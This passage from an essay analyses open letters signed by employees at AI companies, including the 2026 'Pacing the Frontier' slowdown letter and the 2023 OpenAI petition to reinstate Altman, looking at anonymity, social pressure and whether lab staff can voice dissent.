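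The comments from Kratzer, Hadfield and the others show that people at four companies could publicly express hope or hesitation, which is weak evidence against the idea that optimists have to hide their views. But they all did so while signing the letter. Kratzer, like Ben Mann at Anthropic in 2023, was optimistic but admitted that catastrophe was a serious possibility. None of the 70 comments shows how colleagues would treat someone who thought the whole letter was foolish.

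The comments also suggest what people avoid saying. Nobody asked their own employer to slow down alone, and several insisted that everyone had to act together. Swante Scholz of Google came closest to an accusation, worrying that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. He used his own name, although Google had a larger share of anonymous signatories than any other company. Jon Wolverton, also at Google, blamed competition at all the labs for keeping work on catastrophic risks to a minimum. Anthropic's commenters mostly wrote about the industry or the world. This fits the prediction that Anthropic's staff find it harder to criticise their own company than to describe the danger, but the letter's focus on coordination between companies could also explain it.

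The anonymous signers said nothing much bolder than the named ones. Only five of the 267 left a comment, and none attacked their employer. One, at Meta, thought people had exaggerated the security skills of advanced models but still feared attacks on hospitals. Another, at Anthropic, was terrified that society was unprepared, and wrote that outsiders "don't realize the debate inside the companies" is whether AI will advance itself past human control in two years or in four.

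That last remark is a rare written description of prevailing opinion at a lab. If it is accurate, the debate there has no place for a colleague who expects people to keep control for decades or permanently. It may not be, because the commenter was generalising about several companies, and people who are terrified of AI tend to discuss it with others who are too. But a doubter who heard colleagues talk this way would have good reason to feel outnumbered, whether or not that was true.

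### Signing so that others can see it

Some people signed partly to change what their colleagues believed about one another. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the world may need ways to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future, and thought it was valuable to show broad agreement.

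Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the labs, in China as well as the United States, realise that everyone else wants a slowdown too. Such a realisation would correct pluralistic ignorance if most employees did privately want a slowdown.

The letter could not establish a consensus among staff at the three companies. Only about one in 25 of them signed it, and although the signers agreed that the tools should exist, some opposed using them now. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, nevertheless said he was glad that "this is consensus across labs". Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the companies' staff had reached a "strong consensus".

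Nanda and Johnston may be right about private opinion. The number of senior signatories from rival firms is impressive, and many employees who agree with a letter never sign it. But an optimist at Anthropic would see their chief executive, their chief science officer and hundreds of colleagues on the list. If employees took the list for a consensus, the letter might make some worried people more willing to speak and some optimists less willing, though there is no evidence yet of either effect.

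### Nowhere to sign against it

At least three-quarters of Anthropic's staff did not sign the letter, and nobody knows why, since a petition doesn't record disagreement or any other reason for not signing. Some probably never saw the letter. Others may have agreed with it but disliked petitions, distrusted the US government, or thought the wording too weak, as Soares did. Others may have thought the danger negligible.

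The number of signatures doesn't show what the employees who didn't sign think of the letter. If 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees signed, the other 900 could all agree with the letter but be too busy to sign, or 600 of them could think it is nonsense and keep that to themselves. The count therefore can't show whether a safety-branded lab has many silent optimists, which is the most important question at such a lab. Researchers could at least ask employees in an anonymous survey.

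Opponents of the letter spoke up, but few of them worked at the labs. The Next Web quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait for American labs that paced themselves, and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who pointed out that the signers could just stop. The most prominent insider to oppose it was Zuckerberg, who risks nothing at Meta by saying what he thinks.

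A rival letter appeared that summer, dated four days before "Pacing the Frontier". Willison describes it as a defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and an attempt to head off government limits on them. But its 235 signers were companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and eventually OpenAI, so an engineer who thought fears of runaway AI were overblown could not sign it. It also addressed a different question. If someone had asked the same employees to sign a statement that AI research should continue at full speed, the number who signed at each company, and the share who hid their names, would have been a far better guide to which opinion is risky to express there.

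### Google and OpenAI staff against the Pentagon

Five months earlier, in late February 2026, many employees of two of the same companies, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter that put more pressure on their bosses. In "We Will Not Be Divided", they urged their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the US military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight.

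The letter plainly describes the problem of pluralistic ignorance. The signers accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that its rival would back down. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes them as writing that this could succeed only if "none of us know where the others stand". They also described the letter's purpose as creating "shared understanding and solidarity", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

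This letter gained many more signatures after people heard of it. Axios counted just over 200 on 27 February, and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450. Fortune (2026) reports nearly 900 by 10 March. Some of the growth must have come from the organisers publishing early, whereas "Pacing the Frontier" had most of its names before publication. Even so, the growth resembles what happens when people discover that others share their views.

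Most signers in Engadget's count, almost 400, worked at Google, and the rest worked at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI had more signers, with 330 to Google's 191. So the willingness of Google's staff to sign letters depended on the subject, as would be expected if the concerns that are risky to raise differ between companies. About half of the signers in Engadget's count were anonymous, compared with 35% of Google's signers in July. Military contracts were already contentious at Google, and the higher share is consistent with people there feeling less safe discussing them than the future of AI. At OpenAI, Altman told staff that the company shared Anthropic's limits, which may have reassured some employees and given others less reason to sign.

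Other letters suggest a similar pattern, in which employees seem to hide their names most when they criticise their employer. Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter about confidentiality agreements were anonymous, according to The Hill. In late 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees warned their chief executive that the company's approach to AI would damage democracy, jobs and the planet, and Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*, reports that none of them gave a name. This can only be a rough pattern, because there are few letters and they were organised in different ways. Still, the anonymous share at Anthropic, 24%, is well below that on any of the letters aimed at employers, which makes it look less like a result of fear of colleagues.

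### The petition to bring back Altman

The 2023 OpenAI staff letter achieved its aim, but it is hard to interpret. In November of that year, after the board fired Sam Altman, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to fire Altman, also signed. Altman returned within days.

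Nine in ten employees signed the letter, but some may have done so under pressure. That December, Business Insider cited an employee who said that a group of long-serving staff with a lot of money at stake had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on a Sunday night to urge them to sign. By the same account, hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft. Most of the staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his removal endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many clearly were angry with the board, but neither the signatures nor one employee's account shows how many people signed reluctantly.

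The high signing rate created pressure. When 700 out of 770 people have signed a public list, anyone can work out who the other 70 are. One OpenAI interpretability paper had nine authors who still worked at the company, and by one count only five of them had signed, well below the company's average. Nine people are too few to prove anything, but colleagues could notice the four missing names and wonder whether those people had sided with the board.

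Thousands of Anthropic employees didn't sign "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, so nobody could have identified a doubter by a missing signature. No signer seems to have complained of pressure. But within a team, an engineer who hasn't signed when their manager and ten closest colleagues have is about as conspicuous as those 70 were at OpenAI.
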